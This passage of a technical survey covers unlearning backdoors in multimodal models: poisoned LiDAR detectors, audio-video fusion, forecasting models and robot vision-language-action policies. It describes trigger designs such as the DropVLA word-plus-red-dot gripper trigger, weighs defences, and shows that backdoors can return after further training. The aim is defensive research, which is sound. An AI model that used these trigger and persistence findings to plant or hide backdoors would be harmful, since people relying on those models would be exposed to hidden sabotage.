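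Some of that 73% probably has little to do with a backdoor. When Parsons and Li repeated the experiment with a random cluster of the same size, the success rate was 42%, and the person went undetected every time. A thousand extra points in a ball about two metres across, where somebody is standing, might well confuse even an unpoisoned detector. Because the comparison is with a random cluster rather than an unpoisoned detector, it doesn't separate this effect from the backdoor's. To judge an unlearning method on this attack, a defender should compare the repaired detector with a clean one rather than expect the ASR to reach zero.

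The results also come from a single training run and count boxes with confidence scores as low as 0.1. On another detector, SECOND, the random cluster did better than the designed one at that threshold (56.5% against 47.5%), but the designed cluster did better at a threshold of 0.5 (25.5% against 8.0%).

Clean mAP on PointPillars fell by 6.1 points. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of the drop to the extra fine-tuning, because the model with the random cluster lost 7.7 points. But that model also learned from poisoned scans, so the same fine-tuning on clean scans would be a fairer control.

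This attack is hard to unlearn mainly because all the training labels are correct. The poisoned scans show cars with the cluster attached, labelled as cars. A defender who found all 16 scans couldn't repair the model by correcting their labels, and gradient ascent on them would teach the detector to miss cars. The defender would instead have to create correctly labelled examples of pedestrians and cyclists with the cluster for the forget set. These points follow from the design of the attack. Parsons and Li didn't test any defences, although they argue that most existing ones would transfer badly because they are designed for inputs with one label and one feature vector, while a scan contains many objects.

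### Sound and video

In *Look, Listen, and Attack*, Hammoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared early and late fusion directly. They poisoned 10% of the training data in Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips of activities that people can recognise by ear. They trained a video network and an audio network separately. For early fusion, they then trained a new classifier on the features from both networks. For late fusion, they combined the two networks' class scores. The table gives the range of ASRs over eight video triggers and two audio triggers.

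| Poisoned modality | Late fusion | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 63–75% | 98–99.8% |
| Audio only | 71–78% | 92–94% |
| Both | 99.3–100% | 99.8–100% |

In late fusion, the clean network's output can sometimes override the poisoned one's. Hammoud and colleagues suggest late fusion as a defence for an owner who pays an outside firm to train the most expensive modality and trains the others in-house. The defence is weak because the attack still worked on at least about two thirds of inputs. Early fusion gave almost no protection, although it was more accurate than late fusion on clean clips (84.7% against 80.3% without poisoning).

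A trigger in the audio controlled the combined output most of the time, which is surprising because the audio network was poor at its ordinary task. Without poisoning, the audio network alone classified only 49% of clean clips correctly, compared with 81% for the video network. A modality that adds little to accuracy can still carry an effective backdoor, so a defender shouldn't leave it until last.

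In the models with both modalities poisoned, each network learned its own complete backdoor, so either trigger should work alone, unlike in a dual-key backdoor. The first two rows of the table give a rough estimate of what would remain if a defender repaired one network perfectly and overlooked the other. The remaining backdoor would work on roughly 63% to 78% of inputs in late fusion and more than 90% in early fusion. The estimate is rougher for early fusion because the final classifier would have learned from two poisoned networks.

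Some of the video triggers were ordinary faults: motion blur, compression glitches, and a lag of two or three frames. These triggers had attack success rates of at least 97% in video-only models. The earlier warning about pasting doesn't apply to the lag, which puts the video out of sync with the audio. A forget set that delays the video and leaves the audio unchanged therefore reproduces exactly what the attacker does.

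A video trigger is much harder to reconstruct than an image trigger. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values to search, and a clip of 32 such frames has 4.8 million. For this reason, Hammoud and colleagues considered Neural Cleanse and I-BAU too computationally demanding to run on video. They tried pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, but clean accuracy fell to chance while the attack success rate stayed very high.

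### Motion sensors and forecasts

Phones and watches contain accelerometers and gyroscopes, whose readings a model can use to recognise what people are doing or identify them by how they walk. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) describes an attack on such models in which a separate network adds a small disturbance to each new reading to produce the label the attacker wants. The network learns to do this by sending readings to the classifier and observing its outputs. Despite the paper's title, this isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, because the attacker never alters the training data or the weights.

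This attack plants no rule for unlearning to remove. That may also be why neuron pruning and activation clustering, which look for traces of poisoning, did little against it. A defender who sees strange outputs from a motion classifier should first check whether the training data could have been poisoned.

Better evidence about removing backdoors from models that use sensor readings comes from forecasting. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted 13 existing defences to models that forecast many parallel series, or channels, such as traffic counts from different roads. The attacks put a trigger in 30% of the channels to make the model forecast a chosen curve for those channels.

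Forecasts are numerical and rarely match the attacker's target exactly, so Nguyen and colleagues use mean absolute error instead of attack success rate (ASR). On clean inputs, they measure the forecast's error against the true values, which should stay low after a defence. On triggered inputs, they measure its error against the attacker's curve, which should rise. These are the results on traffic data for four defences applied after training, averaged over three models. One attack used a fixed random trigger, and the other, BackTime, generated a different trigger for each input.

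| Defence | Clean error, fixed trigger | Distance from attacker's curve, fixed trigger | Clean error, BackTime | Distance from attacker's curve, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 17.8 | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 19.0 | 30.9 | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 19.0 | 31.6 | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| NAD (distillation) | 18.8 | 26.8 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| IMS (searches for the trigger) | 19.2 | 17.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 |

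The first three defences weakened the backdoors, particularly with the fixed trigger, but made forecasts slightly worse. All three need some trusted clean data. The defence that searches for the trigger had almost no effect. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because it searches every channel when only some carry the trigger, so its reconstruction is spread across too many channels.

With their own method, TimeGuard, the forecast's distance from BackTime's curve rose to 39.3, and the clean error was 18.0. TimeGuard works during the original training by learning mainly from channels that look reliable, so it prevents a backdoor rather than removing one. A large distance from the attacker's curve doesn't prove that a forecast is right, because the trigger may have shifted it to another wrong curve.

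Time series also make it harder to separate the forget set from the preservation set. These models read 12 time steps and predict the next 12, and the training windows move forward one step at a time, so each reading appears in up to 24 windows. A poisoned stretch of data therefore affects many windows that a defender might otherwise treat as clean.

Nobody seems to have tested these methods on a backdoored motion classifier. Motion readings, like forecasting data, have several channels over time, so the forecasting results are probably the closest guide. But a classifier has a fixed list of labels, so searching for its trigger might work better than it does for a forecasting model.

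### Robot policies

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Some policies also read the positions of the robot's joints. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) gave such policies triggers that combine joint state with the camera image.

Most defences for these policies work at run time. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) describes one that finds image tokens that attract abnormal attention and reconstructs the image without the trigger. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, monitor the policy's internal uncertainty. They also note that one of the two attacks they studied survives when a user adapts the policy with clean data.

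*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) changes a model's weights to remove unwanted behaviours learned from ordinary demonstrations rather than from a planted trigger. The method updates the vision encoder first, then the projector, then the upper layers of the language model, because a change to one part can leave the behaviour in another. On a collection of real-robot recordings, this method and gradient ascent both scored 93 for forgetting, but task success was 78% with this method and 40% with gradient ascent. In robot models too, then, gradient ascent can remove a behaviour by damaging the model's other abilities.

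The first clear test of backdoor unlearning on a robot policy appears to be in *TMT* (2026), a paper mainly about detection. The method keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored policy, f₀, and trains another copy, f, to lower:

average of ‖f(o, u) − f₀(o, u)‖² + ‖f(o′, u) − f₀(o, u)‖²

Here u is the instruction, o is what the robot observes without the trigger, and o′ is what it observes with the trigger. The first term preserves normal behaviour. The second, a targeted forgetting loss, trains the policy to make the same movement with the trigger as the old policy made without it, so the defender doesn't need a clean policy to copy.

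To get matching observations, the method runs the frozen policy in the untriggered scene and repeats the same movements in a copy that contains the trigger. The robot is in the same position in both scenes at every step, and only the trigger differs. This also solves the pasting problem when the trigger is a physical object, because the object is part of the scene and any simulated sensor would register it.

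After this training, the policies completed their original task in 92.2% to 95.5% of triggered runs, and success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2%. Task success is a stricter measure than ASR here, because a robot that ignored the attacker's goal but dropped the object would still fail the task.

These results are for a known trigger, because the defender must be able to reproduce it. One of the three attacks in the paper, DropVLA, opens the gripper when the instruction contains "carefully" and a red dot appears in the picture. The formula uses the same instruction for both observations, so the forget examples would carry the whole trigger only if "carefully" were in the untriggered runs as well. The old policy would also have to behave normally when the instruction contains the word but the picture has no dot. If the backdoor had come to depend mostly on the text, as some did in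 visual question answering, the old policy would supply the attacker's movement as the one to copy.

There is no comparable success for a model that fuses a camera with LiDAR, or sound with video. The nearest results are the partial removals in forecasting models and the stronger ones in image encoders, but neither involves multiple sensors whose readings of a scene must be consistent. Paired simulation looks like the most direct approach to try, since a driving simulator can produce the camera image and LiDAR scan of the same scene with and without the trigger. An object detector would be simpler to work with than a robot in one respect, because its outputs don't affect its later inputs. It is not yet known whether a model repaired on simulated scans would also ignore the trigger in real ones.

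## Building the preservation set and testing the removal

For an image classifier, a few hundred correctly labelled photographs can serve as the preservation set. Removing a backdoor from a model that combines several types of input can damage more abilities, and accuracy on ordinary, complete inputs doesn't measure all of them. The defender therefore needs a wider range of training examples, and a separate set to check that the backdoor is gone and the rest of the model still works.

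### What the set must protect

Suppose a delivery robot takes a camera picture, a LiDAR scan and a typed question, and answers questions about what is in front of it. The robot is invented for this example. Its backdoor has a trigger with three parts: a sticker in the picture, a particular word in the question, and a small cluster of extra points in the scan. When all three are present, the robot answers that the path is clear, whatever is in the way. Its preservation set would need six kinds of example:

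| What to protect | Example | Damage it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The joint task | An ordinary picture, scan and question | A general loss of accuracy |
| Each modality's own skill | Reading a sign, which only the camera can do | One encoder gets worse while another hides it |
| Links between modalities | "How far away is the red box?" | The robot sees the box but takes the distance of something else |
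| Behaviour with an input missing | The same question with the LiDAR off | Wrong answers when a sensor fails |
| Correct answers to partial triggers | The sticker without the word or the points | A new wrong response to part of the trigger |
| Correct answers to lookalikes | Another sticker, a similar word, points from a real post | The robot ignores ordinary things |

Sarwar and colleagues' general objective for multimodal models covers the first three rows, because its preservation term applies to the individual modalities and their fusion. The other three rows are inferences from the backdoor experiments. One InternVL-3 chatbot with a text backdoor refused far more prompts when they came with a plain black picture, so an empty input can change a model's behaviour. Lookalikes matter because people also use words from trigger phrases for ordinary reasons, such as the "new" in the phrase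 that the image generator learned to ignore.

Missing inputs need care because a LiDAR scan without points can mean either that the scanner is off or that nothing reflected the laser, and the right answer depends on which. If the question is always present, the robot has four cases to handle: both sensors working, only the camera, only the LiDAR, or neither. When neither works, the correct answer is that it can't tell.

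Every row should include some scenes where the path really is clear. Otherwise the robot could satisfy the training loss by never answering that the path is clear. The scenes also need to vary. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) warns that the small clean sets used for fine-tuning may not cover the whole training distribution, which risks overfitting and lower clean accuracy. With several modalities, the same number of examples has to cover many more kinds of situation.

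### Damage that joint accuracy can hide

The best evidence on preserving multimodal models comes from work on deleting data and unwanted knowledge. The next three studies don't test backdoor removal, so applying their results to backdoors is an inference.

Cheng and Amiri (2023), in *MultiDelete for Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, wanted a model to forget that certain pictures and texts belonged together while still understanding each picture and each text. They compare this to deleting a user's "like" on a social media post without deleting the user or the post. Their method has three requirements, each with its own loss. If f is the original model, f′ the new one, and f_I and f_T the picture and text encoders, the losses are:

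modality decoupling: distance between f′(Iᵢ, Tᵢ) and f(I_p, T_q)

multimodal knowledge retention: distance between f′(I_r, T_r) and f(I_r, T_r)

unimodal knowledge retention: distance between [f′_I(Iᵢ); f′_T(Tᵢ)] and [f_I(Iᵢ); f_T(Tᵢ)]

Here Iᵢ and Tᵢ are a picture and text whose connection the model should forget, I_r and T_r are a pair to keep, and I_p and T_q come from two different kept pairs, so they don't belong together. The first loss makes the model represent a forgotten pair like a random mismatch. The second preserves the joint representation of other pairs, and the third preserves the separate picture and text vectors of the forgotten pair. The total loss gives all three equal weight.

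Cheng and Amiri then removed one loss at a time. These are the results on NLVR2, a task in which the model decides whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs:

| Version of the method | Test accuracy | Score on forgotten pairs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All three losses | 80.8% | 23.5 |
| Without modality decoupling | 80.3% | 50.3 |
| Without multimodal retention | 77.1% | 25.6 |
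| Without unimodal retention | 79.2% | 25.8 |

Dropping unimodal retention lowered accuracy on the joint task by only 1.6 points, which hid much of the damage to the picture encoder. When Cheng and Amiri tested how well a classifier could recognise pictures from the picture vectors alone, its accuracy was 83.6% with all three losses and 77.9% without unimodal retention, a drop of 5.7 points.

They had trained this classifier on the original model's vectors, so its accuracy would also fall if the vectors had moved without losing any information. Such a shift still matters to a company with other systems that rely on the same encoder. Freezing the encoders and changing only the fusion network prevents it. In Cheng and Amiri's tests, this lowered the average test score only from 84.2 to 83.7, and forgetting was almost as effective. It won't work if the backdoor is in an encoder or if the model,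 like CLIP, has no fusion network to train.

The score on forgotten pairs is harder to interpret. Cheng and Amiri define it as ordinary performance on those pairs, but a model retrained without them scored about 50 on every task, even where it scored 97.8 on the test data. Their discussion suggests that the score measures how well the forgotten pairs can be told apart from the kept ones, with 50 as chance. If so, MultiDelete's average of 28.7 means that the forgotten pairs can be told apart, whereas in the retrained model they can't. After backdoor unlearning, inputs with the trigger shouldn't be distinguishable from other inputs.

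To remove a backdoor, a defender would have to change two of the three losses. Modality decoupling would train the robot to treat a triggered picture and its question as unrelated, but the robot should answer the question correctly. The unimodal loss is riskier because it preserves the encoders' output on the forget set. If that set contains pictures with the sticker and the backdoor is in the picture encoder, the loss would preserve the backdoor. The defender should compute this loss on the same pictures without the sticker.

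Damage can also spread to a modality that nobody meant to change. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Cross-Modal Stability for Visual Unlearning in Multimodal Scenarios*, made audio-visual classifiers forget 5% or 15% of their training pictures and measured accuracy with both inputs and with each one alone. AV-MNIST pairs handwritten digits with recordings of spoken digits, and AVE contains short video clips of 28 kinds of event. CCU is their own method, and the other two are existing ones. The table shows test accuracy before and after unlearning:

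| Dataset and method | Both inputs | Picture only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-MNIST, 5%, Bad-T | 72.9% → 60.9% | 64.0% → 59.5% | 29.6% → 9.1% |
| AV-MNIST, 5%, CCU | 72.9% → 72.5% | 64.0% → 62.2% | 29.6% → 30.9% |
| AVE, 15%, SCRUB | 58.3% → 55.2% | 61.1% → 54.9% | 21.1% → 9.2% |
| AVE, 15%, CCU | 58.3% → 63.0% | 61.1% → 62.3% | 21.1% → 29.6% |

Bad-T was supposed to remove visual information, but it did the most damage to accuracy from sound alone, which fell to about the level of guessing among ten digits. SCRUB on AVE is more worrying for a defender. Accuracy from sound fell by more than half, but accuracy with both inputs fell by only three points, so testing only the joint task would have made the damage look minor.

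CCU avoids this with two preservation terms. One protects the links between modalities by applying a loss like CLIP's to the picture and sound of each example. The other keeps examples of the same class together within each modality.

Xu and colleagues' measure makes CCU's advantage look larger than it is. On AV-MNIST, they report a 95.5% gain in sound accuracy over a model retrained without the forgotten pictures. That model was a poor reference because it recognised only 15.8% of digits from sound, although its training data lacked only 5% of the pictures. Compared with the original model, CCU gained 1.3 percentage points. A defender should record the accuracy of each modality before unlearning and compare later results with those figures.

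### Choosing the form of each example

A defender can sometimes present the same example in several ways, for instance by replacing a picture with a caption. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, tested whether this affects unlearning. They wanted LLaVA-1.5 to stop complying with unsafe requests about pictures, and wrote each training example in three forms: a picture with a question, a caption with a question, and a picture with a generic prompt. They used NPO for forgetting and added a preservation loss on safe requests. These are the results for different forget sets:

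| Forget set | Unsafe requests refused or answered irrelevantly | Safe requests refused or answered irrelevantly |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| 1,000 joint | 35.3% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 text-only | 58.8% | 26.0% |
| 341 picture-only | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| 500 joint and 500 text-only | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| 500 joint and 1,000 text-only | 97.5% | 35.1% |

The last mixture produced the best forgetting but was also the largest, and it made the model fail on more than a third of safe requests. With 1,000 examples in total, the even mixture scored between joint and text-only examples in both columns. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of mixing from the benefit of having more examples. An irrelevant answer also counts as successful forgetting, so a badly damaged model could score well in the first column.

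Yao and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence for mixing. They tried to make the same model forget how to rate the harmfulness of a group of COVID memes. With 250 examples in any single form, the model still rated 71% to 81% of the target memes correctly. With 50 joint and 150 text-only examples, this fell to 22.7%, although the forget set was smaller. Accuracy on the memes to be kept was also lower, at 68.8% compared with 75% to 78%. With 250 examples in each of the three forms, accuracy on the target memes fell to 0.7%. Random guessing among the three possible ratings would do far better, so the model had probably learned to avoid the correct one.

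Yao and colleagues then developed ModRoute, which replaces the picture with a caption in the examples where the loss is most sensitive to the picture. When it converted half of the examples, its combined score for forgetting and preservation was 0.847, compared with 0.581 when the researchers chose that half at random. But random selection reached 0.826 when they converted three quarters, so ModRoute's advantage depends a lot on the share converted. Converting all the examples gave only 0.575.

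ModRoute converts the same share of examples in the forget set and the preservation set, so it is hard to tell from an example's form which set it came from. If every forget example for the robot had all its inputs, but most preservation examples lacked one, the robot could learn to behave differently when an input is missing. This risk is an inference. The remedy is to include every form in both sets wherever the trigger allows it.

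Text-only examples often can't represent the trigger. Yao and colleagues say their findings apply most directly to behaviour that words can express, such as unsafe instructions. A caption will probably leave out a small sticker, and even if it mentions the sticker, the words won't produce the same vectors as the picture. Text-only examples may be enough for a trigger word, but removing the sticker or point-cluster trigger requires pictures or scans, respectively.

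### Eight combinations for a three-part trigger

The robot's trigger has three parts, each present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Which of them belong in the forget set depends on the rule the robot has learned:

| Sticker | Word | Points | All three parts needed | Any one part enough | Word alone enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Preserve | Preserve | Preserve |
| Yes | No | No | Preserve | Forget | Preserve |
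| No | Yes | No | Preserve | Forget | Forget |
| No | No | Yes | Preserve | Forget | Preserve |
| Yes | Yes | No | Preserve | Forget | Forget |
| Yes | No | Yes | Preserve | Forget | Preserve |
| No | Yes | Yes | Preserve | Forget | Forget |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Forget | Forget | Forget |

If all three parts are needed, only the last combination goes in the forget set and the other seven go in the preservation set. If any one part is enough, all seven combinations that contain a part go in the forget set, and only the scenes without any trigger go in the preservation set. The last column is for a backdoor that was meant to need several inputs but came to depend on the text, as several did in the dual-key experiments.

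All eight rows should have the correct answer. If a crate blocks the path, the robot should report it whether or not the scene contains a sticker, a trigger word or extra points. The defender can make all eight versions from one scene and label them with the same answer. When adding the sticker and the points, the defender must also keep the camera and LiDAR data consistent with each other.

To find out which column applies, the defender runs the backdoored robot on a few hundred scenes in each combination and counts how often it wrongly says the path is clear. Any combination where this happens clearly more often than in untriggered scenes belongs in the forget set. Real backdoors don't always follow a clean rule. For example, the dual-key backdoor with the magenta square was often triggered by the word alone, so questions with only the word belonged in its forget set too.

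If the training loss rewards the correct answer in both sets, putting an example in the wrong set does little harm, because it only changes how much weight the example gets. Some examples do need to contain the full trigger, since training on partial triggers alone may leave the backdoor in place. If the defender sampled all eight combinations equally, only one example in eight would contain the full trigger, so the defender may want to include more of those.

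#### Gradient ascent on partial triggers

Mistakes in the forget set do much more harm with gradient ascent, because it trains the model away from whatever answers the set contains. Suppose the defender puts every poisoned-dataset example that contains the sticker, the word or the points into the forget set with its original label. Only the examples with the full trigger have the attacker's answer. The others may be correctly labelled, like the one-part examples that Walmer and colleagues used to make their dual-key backdoors respond only to the full trigger. In their data, a defender who made this mistake would collect two correctly labelled examples for every mislabelled one.

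Take a scene with the sticker and a crate, in which the robot gives the correct answer with probability p. Each step of ascent changes the score for that answer by

change in score = −η × (1 − p)

where η is the step size. If p is 0.95, the score falls by only 0.05η. By the time p has fallen to 0.5, each step lowers it by 0.5η, and as p approaches zero, by nearly η. The damage starts slowly and speeds up. If the forget set had equal numbers of all seven triggered combinations, six out of seven examples would be teaching the robot to give wrong answers.

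The robot could end up worse than before, because a sticker alone might now make it misread the scene, while the original backdoor needed three parts. If it answered "a bicycle" instead of "a crate", the ASR would still be zero. Ordinary preservation examples might not prevent this, because none contains a sticker. TBAR could have a similar problem with a mislabelled forget set, since it relies mainly on its scaling factor to limit damage.

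### Turning the grid into a test

The same eight combinations can be used to test the repaired robot, but with scenes that were not used for the unlearning or for choosing its settings. Each scene used to measure ASR must have something blocking the path, because otherwise "the path is clear" would be a correct answer.

Even if the robot never gives the target output in the test, its true ASR may not be zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no activations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

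p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

For n = 300, p is 0.99%, so a defender who sees no activations in 300 trials can bound the ASR at about 1%. Seven of the eight combinations contain at least one part of the trigger, so the full test needs 7 × 300 = 2,100 trials. A two-part trigger would need 900 trials and a four-part trigger 4,500. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the defender would need about 3,000 trials per combination.

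The 95% confidence applies to each combination separately. If the defender wants 95% confidence that all seven rates are below 1%, a standard correction is to divide the 5% error by seven. That requires 492 trials per combination, or 3,444 in total. A single activation in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, but it doesn't prove that the unlearning failed.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive frames from one camera show almost the same scene, so they count as far fewer than 300 trials. It is better to use 300 different scenes and make all eight versions of each, which gives 2,100 triggered inputs and 300 untriggered ones for comparison.

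A precise dual-key backdoor hardly responds to partial triggers, so finding no activations on them may be only weak evidence that unlearning worked. With the best tuned patch in the visual question answering experiments, 300 inputs with the patch alone would produce no activations about 55% of the time even before unlearning. The defender should run the same test on the backdoored robot before unlearning, for comparison. A low activation rate after unlearning still helps rule out a new response to that part of the trigger.

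The bound also applies only to the trigger and the kinds of scene in the test, so a test with a reconstructed trigger doesn't cover the attacker's actual trigger. Testing with a trigger that the defender planted doesn't solve this problem. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), researchers planted a second backdoor in an already backdoored text retriever (a model that finds documents for a search system), then unlearned the second one. The second backdoor went from working on every tested example to working on none, but the original persisted. This is evidence against the "vaccination" that Bouger and colleagues proposed, at least for this kind of model.

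### Checking for new faults

A repaired robot should give the same answer to all eight versions of a scene. To check for trigger shifting, testers can count the scenes the robot gets right only without the full trigger and those it gets right only with it. Suppose that out of 300 scenes, there are 12 of the first kind and three of the second. If the trigger had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.5% of the time, so the trigger may still be influencing the robot's answers, even if no answer is the one the attacker wanted. The check needs scenes with a clear path as well as blocked ones, because the robot may have learned never to say "clear" when it detects the trigger.

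The defender should also test the robot on questions that depend on one sensor, questions that need both, and lookalikes of every part of the trigger, and should repeat the tests with each sensor switched off. The defender should report these results separately, because SCRUB's loss of accuracy on sound would have been easy to miss in an average. To catch such losses, the defender should compare the results with the backdoored robot's own scores, which are a fair reference on inputs that don't activate the backdoor.

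If the robot gets 90% of 300 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so a two-point drop in one modality could easily be chance. The defender would need about 900 questions to bring the margin down to two points. The comparison would be more sensitive if the defender asked both versions of the robot the same questions and counted the answers that changed.

### Whether the backdoor returns

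Owners often train a model further after repairing it, for instance to adapt it to a new city or customer. This could bring back a backdoor that unlearning has only suppressed. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that developed ULRL, tested this on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They applied several defences, then trained each repaired model for five passes over 1,000 pictures, a small number of which had the trigger and the attacker's label.

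The backdoors returned quickly after further training, whichever practical defence had been used to repair the model. For a pruning method and a fine-tuning method that had initially worked very well, the ASR rose back to averages of roughly 82% and 85%. A model that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same training, which suggests that the training revived the old backdoors rather than teaching the models new ones.

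Models repaired with real triggered pictures and their correct labels also kept a low ASR. This is the best evidence so far for building a forget set from the real trigger and correct answers. One of the defences that failed had used reconstructed triggers, so a reconstruction good enough to lower the ASR may not keep it low. However, the triggers were all in a single modality, and the researchers didn't test multimodal models.

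They think this happens because most defences leave the weights so close to those of the backdoored model that a little training can move them back. Their method, path-aware minimization, computes each update on a model partway between the repaired one and the backdoored one. This pushes the repaired weights further away, and they report that it kept the ASR low after retraining.

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test on a multimodal model, but with knowledge instead of a backdoor. They made Qwen2.5-VL forget the names of three public figures and then trained it further on some of the same people's pictures, using the original model's answers as labels. The table shows the share of test pictures in which the model still failed to name the person:

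| Unlearning method | Before further training | After 1% of the forget set | After 10% | After 25% | After 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 95.7% | 13.0% | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| HFRU | 99.7% | 84.3% | 92.0% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| MMUnlearner | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 54.7% | 15.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.3% | 68.3% |

For SLUG, which changes a single layer, 1% was about a dozen pictures. After training on them, the model named the forgotten people more often than it had before unlearning, when it failed on 22.7% of pictures. Its accuracy on the people it was supposed to remember also rose, from 21% to 82%. The training seems to have undone much of SLUG's effect on the whole model, rather than just teaching it three names. But Lin and colleagues didn't compare it with a model that had never known these people, so some of the recovery could be new learning.

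Gradient ascent looks durable in the table only because it ruined the model, which could no longer name any of the people whose names it was meant to retain. Durability is worth measuring only in models that still work.

The wording of the question also affected the results. After the same 1% of further training, the HFRU model still failed to name the person in 84.3% of pictures. But when it was asked whether the picture showed a particular person, the share of pictures for which it didn't say yes fell from 96.0% to 38.7%. Testing the robot only with "What is in front of you?" might therefore miss a backdoor that still affects its answer to "Is the path clear?"

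Further training on unrelated pictures, even 1,000 of them, didn't bring the names back, which is mildly reassuring for an owner whose new data contain no triggers. But it did reduce accuracy on the people the model was supposed to remember, so the owner has to repeat the checks on ordinary abilities after each round of training.

For the robot, the defender could make two copies of the repaired model. One would be trained on ordinary new data, and the other on the same data plus a few triggered examples labeled with the attacker's answer. The defender would then run the whole grid on both. A model that never had the backdoor should also get the second kind of training. If the repaired model learns the backdoor much faster than the clean one, part of the old backdoor probably remains. A defender who has only the downloaded model may have no clean model to compare it with, which would make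 it hard to tell a revived backdoor from a new one.
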